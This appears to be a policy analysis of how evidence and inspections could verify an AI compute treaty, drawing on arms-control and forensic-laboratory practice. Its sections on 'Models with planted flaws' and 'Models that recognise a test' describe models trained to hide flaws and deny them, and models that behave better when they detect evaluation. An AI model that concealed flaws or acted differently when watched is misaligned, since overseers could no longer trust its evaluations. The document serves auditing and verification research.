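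Evaluators can disagree even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a model reveals a dangerous ability in one attempt out of 1,000, and two laboratories each make 300 independent attempts. Each has a 26% chance of seeing it. The chance that exactly one of them does is

2 × 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 38%.

When one laboratory finds an ability in a model and another does not, the first is right about the model, and the second has correctly reported that it found nothing. Averaging their results or taking a vote would be a mistake. The first laboratory should give the second its prompt, settings and seed so that the second can reproduce the answer exactly. Evaluators who report finding no danger should state how many attempts they made and what help they gave the model, because the finding means little without those details.

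Evaluators may also be testing slightly different systems. Karvonen and colleagues report that the open model Kimi K2, as served by some companies, was only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version on a rough measure of how the model used its tools. They also describe a fault in Anthropic's service that degraded its answers for weeks before anyone noticed. An evaluator who tested the service during those weeks could have reached a different conclusion from one who tested it earlier, even though the model's name was the same.

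Even with identical weights, the choice of software can affect results. For one of their models, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching between two widely used programs changed the results about as much as compressing part of the model's working memory did. They let users decide whether to accept such a difference. Parties to a treaty would have to agree on this before the evaluation, or the host could dismiss an unwelcome score as a software effect.

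### Who could serve as a designated laboratory

Candidates for designated laboratories include state institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, private evaluators such as the research group METR, and a new international body. Because the weights stay on the host's site, such a laboratory would consist mainly of a team, its own computers inside the audit environment, and the programs it runs there.

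State institutes can hire people with security clearances and protect their equipment from foreign intelligence services, but they work for governments with an interest in the result. The IAEA handles this by including laboratories in rival countries in its network. An AI inspectorate could similarly pair an institute that A trusts with one that B trusts.

Private evaluators may find it easier to attract specialists, but a developer that grants them access can also withdraw it. If the developer also pays them, they have another reason to avoid an unwelcome finding. A treaty could remove much of this pressure by guaranteeing access and paying laboratories from a common budget, whatever they find. The inspectorate would assign the cases, as the head of the OPCW does. Arun and colleagues add that laboratories need to be paid for time spent resolving disagreements as well as for the original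 computation. Evaluators would still be subject to the laws of their home country.

History suggests that the choice depends on how many states join. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties used their own inspectors 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, 47.4% of the mechanisms relied on inspectors from an institution. For a treaty with many members, they recommend a new organisation modelled on the OPCW and advise against using the IAEA. If only A and B joined, they would more likely rely on their own institutes.

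An international body would find it hard to recruit AI engineers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years, so it already loses experienced people. Companies could lend engineers to the body for a year or two, but those engineers would be checking firms that might employ them next.

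Equipment is a smaller obstacle, at least for checking answers. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 random checks a day on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take three large server processors, or at least 30 once the work of imitating the chip's rounding is included. State A's model uses five times as many weights, so it would take about 150 processors, which a modest institute could afford. Replaying A's training steps would require a few hundred AI chips, and fewer laboratories have those.

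### Mistakes that laboratories share

Two laboratories provide much less protection against error if they depend on the same tools, even though their agreement looks just as convincing. Suppose each reaches a wrong result in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If a shared program causes four-fifths of each laboratory's errors, both are wrong in about 4% of cases, 16 times as often.

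Exact replay makes this problem harder to avoid because laboratories must do the arithmetic in the same way. The easiest way is to install the same library, but then a bug in it would give them all the same wrong answers. RepOps, for example, comes from a single company, Gensyn. Laboratories could instead agree on a written specification of the order of operations and write their own programs. Cankaya has shown that this is possible on a small scale, with an imitation program that shares neither code nor hardware with the chips whose results it reproduces.

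Arun and colleagues warn of related faults when several parties rent computers from the same data centre. Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, mentions the varied clusters of the secure audit environment and an earlier project, N-Variant Systems. N-Variant Systems runs several versions of a program and releases a result only if they agree, so an attacker has to find one input that defeats every version. Another project, SAFER PATH, was designed for a variety of processors, but its prototype used 30 identical ones, so it didn't test whether variety helps.

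The newest shared tool is the AI model that does the analysis. Laboratories may use one to write test prompts, read users' conversations or judge whether an answer is dangerous. If they all choose the same model because it is the best available, they will tend to overlook the same things. An instruction hidden in the evidence that misleads the model at one laboratory would probably mislead it at the others. If the model's developer is based in State A, that state could study the model at leisure and prepare files that it misreads. If the developer is based in State B, State A has reason to suspect bias.

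This risk is smaller in the dispute over A's compute limit, because counting weights and replaying training steps require no judgement by an AI. For bans on certain uses and tests of dangerous abilities, each laboratory should use a model from a different developer. Those models may still share errors if they learned from much of the same text, so human experts should reread a random sample of the files that every model passed. If they find no mistakes in 300 files, probably fewer than about 1% of the files that passed contain a violation that a human would have recognised.

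## Blind analysis and control samples

Two laboratories can also agree on a wrong result because both expected it. If State B's analysts believe that State A cheated, they may read a gap in A's training log as weeks of missing records, while A's analysts may attribute it to a computer fault. In blind analysis, an inspectorate withholds information that could create such expectations, such as whose sample it is, what result somebody expects, or which samples are controls with known answers.

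### Hiding whose sample it is

The IAEA codes its swipes to conceal their country of origin, and the OPCW recodes chemical samples before distributing them to laboratories, as Atas shows in a 2026 presentation. Codes can work in these cases because a chemist usually can't tell from a water sample alone which country it came from.

Model weights are much easier to recognise. The number of layers and their sizes form a pattern that few developers share. The vocabulary, the list of tokens a model can read and write, also differs between developers and shows which languages they prioritised. Asking the model who made it may also reveal the developer's name.

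Further training can give a model a false identity. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play "PRISM-4", the product of an invented company. But such training would alter the weights that State B wants to examine. A filter that deletes names from the model's answers would leave the weights intact, but it could also delete evidence. Some *AuditBench* models have a secret geopolitical loyalty, which testers would struggle to find if a filter removed country names.

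A team working in State A's building also knows whose model it is testing, so source blinding mostly fails for whole models. It can work for smaller pieces of evidence that leave the secure audit environment after State A has reviewed them.

| Evidence | What the inspectorate has to remove | What the analysis loses |
|---|---|---|
| Segment of a training log | Names of companies, people, machines and files; dates; chip serial numbers | Comparison with power meters and chip counts |
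| Single computation | Labels and the computation's place in the model | Very little |
| Test output | Names of the model and developer, stock phrases, sometimes the original language | Context, and any flaw that involves the removed words |

Blinding removes the most information from the log segment. The inspectorate can replace dates with hours since the start of the run, so analysts can still check whether the chips could have done the recorded work in the recorded time. But they can't compare the segment with the electricity used in a particular week, so the inspectorate, which holds the key to the codes, would have to do that itself.

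Redaction also changes a log's hash, so the redacted log would no longer match the one State A committed to. To keep them linked, the recorder could build its Merkle tree from individual fields, such as the date or the machine name, and add a random number to each so that nobody could guess a withheld value from its hash. The inspectorate could then withhold a name and show only its hash, and analysts could still check everything else against the root.

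For a single matrix multiplication, analysts receive two tables of numbers and calculate the product. The tables' sizes still give some information about the model's design. Cutting the tables into blocks of a standard size would hide this, but it could change the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the result.

Codes can't hide a segment's origin if every segment in a laboratory's queue comes from State A. The inspectorate would have to mix in segments from State B's developers and from published training runs. Even then, an analyst might often guess which segments are A's, because few developers train models as large.

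According to *Designated Laboratories*, the OPCW also does not publicly disclose which laboratories contribute to which activities. This makes it harder for a host to pressure the analysts. An AI inspectorate could hide the identity of graders who work abroad, but not of the team in the host's building.

### Hiding the expected result

An examiner who checks a colleague's work usually knows what the colleague concluded. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes an alternative used at the Houston Forensic Science Center. In an ordinary firearms case there, the second examiner can see the first one's notes and conclusions, but in a blind verification these are withheld. By the end of 2018 the laboratory had completed 40 blind verifications. The two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of them and settled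 all eight by discussion. Nobody knows how many of these differences would have appeared if the second examiner had seen the notes, but disagreement in a fifth of cases suggests that ordinary verification may be less independent than it appears.

Blinding can stop a compromised computer chip from copying the answer it is supposed to calculate. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya therefore withholds the host's claimed output from the fast chips that re-execute its work. Suppose State B checks State A's training between checkpoints 499 and 500. B's simple control device gives the chips checkpoint 499, the training data and the settings, but withholds A's checkpoint 500. The chips return the weights they calculated, and the device compares them with checkpoint 500. A compromised chip that has not seen checkpoint 500 can pass only by calculating the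 weights correctly.

This adds almost no work, because a calculation needs only its inputs. But checkpoint 500 is also the starting point of the next segment, so if B's device checked that segment first, the chips would already have the answer to the earlier one. The device should therefore check the segments in training order or wipe the chips after each one. It also has to withhold the part of the training log that records the segment's losses.

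A model's answers are harder to check blind. Replaying an answer one token at a time is slow, so the statistical method by Karvonen and colleagues feeds the host's whole answer through the model at once, which gives the chips the tokens they are supposed to verify. The device can still withhold other data, such as intermediate values that the host recorded while the model was producing the answer, and require the chips to reproduce them.

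Human graders can work blind in the same way. The inspectorate can give them a model's answers without the score the host reported or the accusation that led to the test.

### Proficiency tests for chemical laboratories

Control samples test the analysts. The OPCW has used them since 1997 in proficiency tests, normally held twice a year, which determine who may analyse real samples. *OPCW Proficiency Test* (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the design. One laboratory prepares samples such as soil, water and an extract from a wipe, and adds between four and nine chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The participants also receive blanks, which are the same materials without the added chemicals. They have 15 days to report what they found and must support each identification with at least two techniques. Another laboratory evaluates the reports. The scoring treats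 a false accusation as worse than a missed violation, since a participant loses a point for missing a chemical but fails the whole test for reporting one that should not be there.

The preparers often add substances such as diesel fuel to make the work harder. Koester, Alfaro and colleagues (2026), in *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification*, describe how Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory nearly misidentified a compound in the 54th test. A widely used library of chemical readings gave an 85% probability for one compound, but when the chemists made that compound, its readings did not match the sample's. The sample contained a different compound with the same chemical formula, and any laboratory that relied on the library's incorrect entry would have misidentified it.

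In the 58th test, which ended in March 2026, the samples contained seven added chemicals. OPCW (2026) reports that 12 of the 25 regular participants identified all seven with sufficient data and received an A. Eight received a B, three a C and two a D. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but received a D because it didn't supply enough data to support any of them. Nine of the 13 laboratories that did not receive an A had trouble with the same chemical, so their errors were far from independent. Results were much worse in the sixth test, in which no laboratory identified every chemical with the required data, and three of the 24 received no score because they reported false or irrelevant findings (OPCW, 2000).

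Under the criteria in OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a designated laboratory must have outside accreditation and have earned three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. After a failure, the OPCW suspends the laboratory or withdraws its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. A laboratory that made errors must explain the cause in writing before taking the next test. In March 2026, 29 laboratories in 24 countries were designated, four of them under suspension.

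Participants in the OPCW's proficiency tests know that they are being tested, and the blank they receive is labelled. In a real case, the sample, a control and a blank arrive in three unidentified containers, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*. Chemists therefore know less about which container holds the blank in a real case than in the test that qualifies them for it. The OPCW does try to keep the answers from its own analysts. When its laboratory analysed the samples from the eighth test, it excluded its senior chemist, who had been present when the preparers added the chemicals.

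### Houston's blind controls

People who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more false findings and missed more true ones when they thought the test samples were ordinary work. Since 2015, the Houston laboratory has added invented cases to its analysts' normal workload. A separate quality division makes up the names and addresses, prepares the blood, drugs or bullets, and submits them through the police property room. By 2018 the laboratory aimed for these controls to equal 5% of each section's completed work.

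From September 2015 to the end of 2018, the division submitted 973 controls. Analysts completed 901 of them in that time, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as controls. Excluding those 51 and the 40 blind verifications, in which examiners knew about the arrangement, leaves 810 cases. By the sampling rule for clean checks, the true error rate was probably below about 0.4%.

A "satisfactory" result can still be unhelpful. In 51 blind firearms cases up to mid-2021, examiners gave no wrong answers, but they answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. An AI inspectorate should count inconclusive answers separately, because otherwise a laboratory could pass every control by always answering "inconclusive".

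The analysts recognised controls by small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer. Two analysts who sat near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical readings. One examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. A fingerprint control was recognisable from its chain-of-custody record, which listed the quality division as a previous holder.

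Digital custody records would also let analysts identify controls, because a control has no signed entry from the host's recorder. The inspectorate could show analysts only a code and keep the custody record sealed until they report. It should also deposit a commitment to the list of controls and their correct answers before the analysis begins. Otherwise it could dismiss an unwelcome result by claiming that the sample was a control.

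Analysts in Houston get a gift card when they spot a control and lose a dollar when they guess wrong. They also have to explain what gave the control away, to help the division make better ones. The first 400 tubes of blood cost about $16,000, but materials for most other sections cost little. The main expense is labour, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Houston's programme was still running in 2025, when the division submitted about 150 controls to the toxicology section alone, according to Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026).

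Controls can be faulty. In one case, the quality division contaminated a sample that should have contained only cocaine, and an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in it. Controls can also enter real records by mistake. Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) records that the Houston laboratory accidentally uploaded two control DNA profiles to CODIS, the US database that investigators search for suspects. An invented treaty violation that reached a real case file could do much more damage, which is another reason to seal a list of the controls beforehand.

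### Models with planted flaws

The nearest AI equivalent of a spiked soil sample is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it in a blind "auditing game". Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the weights and training data. This suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to measure how much.

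Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of controls in 2026. They chose 14 flaws, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalties, and planted each in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was right.

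| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the openings of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that shifts the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |

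The three most successful tools don't need access to the model's internals, but they need more than a public chat window because the auditor has to control the exact text the model receives. A secure audit environment could allow this without showing anyone the weights. Tools that read or change the model's internal values helped mainly with easier targets. On models that had learned their flaw from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The 2025 game seems to be stronger evidence for the value of internal access, but its auditors were human teams, and the successful ones also had the training data.

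Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. The plain-text tool found more than 80% of the flaws that models had learned from documents. Its advantage was modest for models trained on example conversations, and it largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A state that wanted to hide a flaw would choose the method that made it hardest to detect, so a proficiency test for AI auditors should consist mostly of hard cases.

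*AuditBench* also lacks an equivalent of the chemists' blanks. All 56 models have a flaw, and wrong guesses carry no penalty, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would accuse a clean model. Suppose an auditor finds 58% of flawed models but also raises a false alarm about 10% of clean ones. If 50 models out of 1,000 are flawed, the auditor will correctly accuse 29 and wrongly accuse 95, so fewer than a quarter of the accusations will be right. A treaty would need clean models among the controls and a rule, like the OPCW's, that severely penalises false findings.

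Repeating the same audit may not help much, because the agent tends to miss the same flaws each time. Using chat alone, it found the animal-welfare flaw in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it found the animal-welfare flaw in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. Two laboratories using different methods would therefore cover more flaws than one laboratory working twice as long.

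The analysts would easily tell a 70-billion-weight control from State A's 500-billion-weight model, so a realistic control would have to start from State A's own checkpoint. State A would have to let the inspectorate train a flawed copy inside the audit environment, and both sides would have to watch its destruction afterwards. The inspectorate would also need to introduce new flaws regularly, since auditors can study any published models.

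### Logs with planted inconsistencies

Controls for training logs should be easier to make. The inspectorate could start from a published run that anyone can replay step by step, such as the one by Donaghy and colleagues. It could replace the last weeks with a made-up ending, reduce the number of chips in the record, or insert losses from another run. To test for the violation that State B suspects, it could alter the log of a 167-day run so that it ends on day 145.

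The blanks would be honest logs that include the crashes, restarts and failed chips of a normal training run, so a laboratory that reported every gap as fraud would fail. Each control also needs a full transcript, because re-execution may be the only way to catch a careful forgery, as it was in the trial by Nguyen and colleagues.

If a laboratory finds all of 30 planted inconsistencies, the inspectorate can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of similar ones. At Houston's rate of 5%, a laboratory that handled 300 segments a year would receive 15 controls, so it would take two years to get even this much assurance. A new inspectorate should therefore test its laboratories intensively before the first real inspection.

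These controls show how reliable State B's and the third party's analysis is, but they can't test the host's honesty. State A's computers in the audit environment would recognise any file that A had not supplied, and could behave perfectly whenever one appeared.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the chemicals in a bottle, a model can react to signs that somebody is testing it, because its answer depends on everything in its input. Houston's analysts noticed neat handwriting, and a model may similarly respond to an implausible company name or an unusually tidy dilemma. A host could train a model to do this on purpose, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A model can also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

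Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card (the safety report released with a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal representations associated with this suspicion, the model behaved worse in some cases, so its good results may have depended partly on recognising the tests.

The problem arises only in tests of behaviour, so it does not affect the dispute over State A's compute limit. But a model that hides a dangerous ability during a test could end up on a list of approved models.

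One response is to make the tests more realistic, as Houston did when it began using real street drugs from the police. Evaluators could take recorded conversations from A's service and change only the detail they want to test. To protect users' privacy, this would have to happen inside the audit environment. Evaluators could also give the model the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. A difference in behaviour would be a warning, but no difference would prove little, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

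Auditors can also change the model's internal values, but this can make an audit less successful, as it did with the honesty tool in *AuditBench*. Having the model continue plain text worked better there, perhaps because the model had learned to conceal its flaw mainly in conversation.

Custody instead lets an inspector examine what the model did in normal use. With the network taps in Cankaya's draft, State B chooses which records to examine only after they are made. When the model answers a customer, there is no way to tell whether State B will later pick that answer, so neither the model nor State A can prepare a special one.

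Records of user traffic cover only what users asked. If nobody has tried to use a dangerous ability, the records won't show it, so evaluators still have to write tests for it. They should report the model's score along with how often its output mentioned being tested, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

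## When the evidence is disputed

Suppose State B formally accuses State A of training past the compute limit, and the treaty leaves the decision to three other states. If custody has worked, nobody has to argue about which files are in evidence or whether they have changed since A committed to them. But the three states still have to decide what caused any discrepancy, and a discrepancy looks much the same whether it came from fraud, a faulty chip or a software error. Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, calls this the attribution problem.

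If A can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, the risk of detection won't deter it, but if B treats every software bug as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

| Situation | Innocent explanations | Guilty explanations | Evidence that separates them | Who should bear the burden of proof |
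|---|---|---|---|---|
| A committed file is missing | Disk failure, fire, sabotage | A deleted it | A second copy, or a reconstruction with the right hash | A |
| A file does not match its hash | Damaged disk, converted copy, wrong entry in the index | A changed it | Which parts of the file differ | A |
| A replay gives a different output | Faulty chip, wrong software version | The transcript is false | Replays on other chips, and the pattern of the errors | B at first, then A |
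| The analysing computers disagree | Faulty computer, software bug | One side rigged its machine | Tests with known answers | The owner of the machine that fails them |
| Everything matches, but A says somebody planted the record | Intruder, rigged recorder | A did the training | Signatures, earlier hashes, power readings | A if its own device signed the record, otherwise B |

### A missing file

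State B asks for the last checkpoint before the limit, and State A replies that a disk failure destroyed it. B can't show what the file contained, because only A ever had it. One answer is a rule that missing evidence counts against whoever was required to keep it. Lawyers call this an adverse inference.

A and B would have to write this rule into the treaty, because general international law doesn't go that far. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and nobody could prove who had laid them. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself shift the burden of proof. But such control often keeps the injured state from obtaining direct evidence, so the court allowed "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for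 reasonable doubt.

The judges applied this standard strictly. They did not accept that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines, although Yugoslavia was Albania's ally and a witness said he had seen two of its ships loading mines. But they found that Albania must have known about the operation. Albanian lookouts kept a close watch on the channel, and the minelayers would have needed at least two hours there, passing within about 500 metres of the coast. In a test on a moonless night, observers on shore could see and hear a blacked-out boat.

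By that standard, one lost checkpoint would prove little. The case against A would be much stronger if the other 999 checkpoints were intact and A's chips had drawn full power for three weeks after the declared end of the run.

The main objection to an adverse inference is that accidents and sabotage also destroy files, just as the attack on the Karaj workshop destroyed an IAEA camera. The rule could give B a reason to sabotage A's archive, since every file B destroyed would count against A.

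The treaty can reduce this danger by specifying how A must store the files. Suppose A keeps every checkpoint at two sites, and each site independently loses one file in 1,000 per year. The chance of losing both copies of a particular checkpoint in the same year is then about one in a million, and a saboteur would have to reach both sites. If A loses both copies and can't recreate the checkpoint from the one before it, the other states could treat that part of the run as unverified. That would justify a closer look at power readings and network traffic, but it would be less than a finding of guilt.

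### A file that does not match its hash

A single hash can't distinguish a damaged file from a doctored one. If State A originally committed to the root of a Merkle tree built from small blocks of the file, the block hashes can help by showing which blocks changed. A's one-terabyte checkpoint would consist of a million one-megabyte blocks, whose hashes take up only 32 megabytes. A bad spot on a disk damages one or a few blocks, whereas further training changes almost every weight and therefore almost every block.

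The burden should be on A, since A could have checked the file before handing it over. B could safely allow a second attempt within a few days instead of failing A outright, as in Cankaya's draft. Only the file that A committed to will match the hash, so the extra time doesn't help A cheat.

### A replay with a different result

A failed replay is harder to interpret because a faulty chip can produce wrong numbers without warning, even when no one has cheated. Engineers call this silent data corruption. These errors can go undetected by the error-correcting codes that computers use to detect damaged data, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026). *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) adds that they can arise in parts of a chip that have no such protection.

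*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of silent data corruption from Meta and Google. Over 54 days of training a model on about 16,000 chips, Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. At Meta's rate per chip, State A's 20,000 chips would have about 20 such interruptions in 145 days.

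Meta's figure includes only the errors the company noticed. When developers notice an error, they typically pause the run, look for the faulty chip and return to an earlier checkpoint, so even an unaltered log contains gaps and repeated work. Tyagi and colleagues introduced faults into 7,664 small training runs and found that language models tolerate rare errors, although some kinds of fault ruined the training. If an error goes unnoticed and the model still turns out well, the wrong numbers stay in the record, and a correct replay will produce different ones.

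Suppose that another 20 errors in A's run went unnoticed, each in a different one of its 1,000 segments. If B picks ten segments at random, the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

An honest State A would fail nearly one such audit in five.

To find the cause, the laboratory should repeat the replay on different chips. If the new result matches the record, the laboratory's equipment was at fault. If the two replays agree with each other but not with the record, either A's original run was faulty or the transcript is false, and the burden passes from B to A.

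The pattern of errors may support A's explanation. Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults in the design of Nvidia's H100 chip and collected more than 6,000 error patterns. One fault in a unit that multiplies matrices produced small patches of wrong numbers with the same bit flipped, and another in the chip's fast memory corrupted a whole row. If A knows which chip did the disputed work, inspectors can test it for the same pattern, although some faults appear only at certain voltages or temperatures.

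A could flip some bits to imitate a bad chip, but a patch of wrong numbers in one step can't account for weeks of extra training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's memorisation test would also help, because it doesn't require an exact match. A checkpoint from an honest run with one faulty calculation should still show the effect of the data listed just before it.

### Thirty-six false alarms a year

Innocent mismatches become routine when inspectors check a model's everyday answers on a large scale. Suppose they make 10,000 checks a day and one in 100,000 produces an innocent mismatch:

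10,000 × 365 / 100,000 = 36.5.

That is about 36 false alarms a year, or one every ten days.

These alarms wouldn't hide large-scale cheating. If one record in 1,000 were false, inspectors would find about ten a day, far too many to be chance. If one in a million were false, they would find three or four a year, and about ten out of eleven alarms would still have innocent causes. The number of alarms wouldn't reveal the cheating, because an honest state would have 47 or more by chance in about one year out of 20.

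The source of the alarms is more informative. If 36 alarms fell at random on 20,000 chips, the chance that at least two came from the same chip would be about 3%. Two alarms from one chip therefore suggest that it is defective or that somebody used it for undeclared work.

Cankaya's draft recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are normal and what causes them. To estimate the normal rate to within about 20%, testers need roughly 100 false alarms, which means ten million checks. That would take nearly three years at 10,000 checks a day, or 100 days at 100,000 a day. State A would also have an incentive to use unreliable chips during the test, since a high normal rate would make it easier to pass off later violations as false alarms. The testers should therefore include chips that B and neutral states bought separately.

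*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls for joint tests with threat models agreed in advance, disclosed funding, independent replication and confidence intervals. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods for the nuclear test-ban treaty before states adopted them. Daley considers that pace much too slow for AI and suggests short test cycles that could begin unofficially.

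### Disagreeing computers and agreed steps

When the clusters in the secure audit environment disagree, neither side should be trusted by default, since either could have a motive to rig its machine. The clusters can repeat the job along with some control computations whose answers everyone knows. If one cluster fails a control, its owner has to explain the failure and replace the machine. If every cluster passes, a neutral state can act as referee, as in Verde.

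Cankaya's draft says that the two sides need to agree in advance on a procedure with increasing levels of disclosure, which must end in a finding of either technical error or malice. It leaves the steps open, but they might look like this:

1. Within a day, the laboratory repeats the check on different chips.
2. Within a week, A explains the mismatch and supplies the repair records of the chips involved.
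3. The computers in the secure audit environment examine the records from just before and just after the disputed one.
4. Inspectors test the suspect hardware, and a laboratory from a neutral state repeats the whole analysis.
5. The states that decide disputes hear both sides.

Each step exposes more of A's secrets, so B should have to show why the previous step wasn't enough. But going further also helps A if A is innocent, because the confidence of a finding depends on how much access the investigators had. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect that investigators with the weights and training data can give a reproducible account of causes, while those who see only a model's answers can offer just low-confidence findings.

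Requiring every investigation to end in a clear answer may be unrealistic, because some faults never recur and nobody will find out what caused them. The parties could allow a fixed number of unexplained mismatches per year, based on the earlier tests, and require A to account for any beyond that.

### Altered records from a Moscow laboratory

Sports officials have already had a long dispute over doctored computer records. In 2018 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) reinstated Russia's national agency, RUSADA, on condition that it deliver authentic data from the Moscow anti-doping laboratory for 2011 to 2015. WADA copied the laboratory's database in January 2019. In *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), three arbitrators at the Court of Arbitration for Sport had to decide whether the data were genuine.

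WADA also had an older copy from a whistle-blower. When its experts compared the staff's messages in the two versions, they found three with different contents, ten that were new and 25 that had disappeared. One message in the older copy read only "Tim, we will soon be giving it". In the 2019 version, a long message about making samples look dirty and taking money from athletes had replaced it. The changes incriminated the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, who had publicly alleged a state doping programme.

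RUSADA's expert objected that nobody could verify the whistle-blower's copy. The arbitrators therefore looked first at traces in the 2019 data. WADA's experts had recovered deleted fragments from it containing the original wording. The altered messages had identification numbers that were out of chronological order, and those that had become too long for their original space were stored in two pieces. WADA's lawyer asked RUSADA's expert for even a theoretical explanation of how the recovered text could have got there if it wasn't genuine. The expert suggested that the whistle-blower might have planted it. The chairman ruled this out because there was no evidence for it, and the expert had no other explanation. The arbitrators then accepted the whistle-blower's copy as support for the remaining changes.

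They examined the innocent explanation just as closely. The laboratory's system administrator said he had set the clock back to 2015 and deleted files to keep an unstable system running. Russian experts said he had deleted 450 backups to free up space, but about 93% of the disk was already empty. RUSADA itself had submitted a report that found no signs of instability. Nobody had told WADA about this work, even though the two sides had corresponded at length about preserving the evidence.

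The arbitrators didn't have to establish who made the changes, and WADA never accused RUSADA of making them. Under the rules, RUSADA was responsible for delivering authentic data even if somebody else interfered. RUSADA (2021) complained that it had been punished over data to which it never had access. WADA (2021) quotes the arbitrators' answer that the system would be "toothless" if a national agency could escape by blaming its government. That answer is even more convincing for a treaty on AI, because State A can give orders to its own companies, whereas RUSADA had no power over the investigators who controlled the laboratory.

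### Planted records and fabricated logs

Suppose the hashes from the network taps lead inspectors to records of 22 extra days of training. The records match the hashes and replay correctly, but A says an intruder planted them.

A successful replay can't settle this, because B could have stolen the checkpoint, trained it further on its own chips and produced a consistent transcript. But B would also have had to get the right traffic through A's taps at the time. If A's own device signed the hashes and A received copies every day without objecting, A should have to show how the intruder did it. A also has to explain why its chips drew full power for those 22 days.

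In the Corfu case, Albania suggested that somebody might have laid the discovered minefield after the explosions. The ICJ rejected this because Albania offered no evidence and the explosions would then have required a second, unknown set of mines in a channel the British navy had already swept. An unsupported claim that an unknown intruder tampered with weights or logs deserves similar treatment.

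The file that B says a defector copied has no signature from A's device, so here the burden is on B to prove where it came from. As with the whistle-blower's copy from Moscow, supporting evidence that B couldn't have created, such as matching hashes in the tap records, would make the file more convincing.

A language model can easily fabricate an entire training log, with months of plausible timestamps, error messages and falling losses. Statistical checks may miss the forgery, as they did in the trial by Nguyen and colleagues. The Moscow forgers left traces because they edited an existing database, but someone who writes a whole log from scratch leaves no deleted fragments to recover.

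A forger will find it much harder to make the log agree with evidence it doesn't control. If A invents a log after the accusation, that log won't match the hashes A sent out during the run. If A planned the deception from the start, it could send out hashes of a false log day by day, so inspectors also need to compare the log with the power meters, the chip count and the tapped traffic. Follow-up questions give a forger more chances to be caught. In October 2019, Russian officials gave WADA more data that appeared to support their account, but WADA's experts found signs that somebody had altered it in the days before the handover.

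### Proving a negative

An innocent State A can prove that a particular record is correct, but it cannot prove that no secret run took place anywhere. Daley writes, "We will not prove the negative," and instead proposes making serious cheating detectable early enough for other states to respond.

Governments then have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, which would have required the inspections.

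Daley also warns that opponents of an agreement can present every conceivable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify it. If B demands more access in response, A fears espionage and offers less, which leaves B with more doubt than before. With one false alarm every ten days, such opponents would always have a recent one to cite. The inspectorate should therefore publish the expected number of false alarms before the treaty takes effect.

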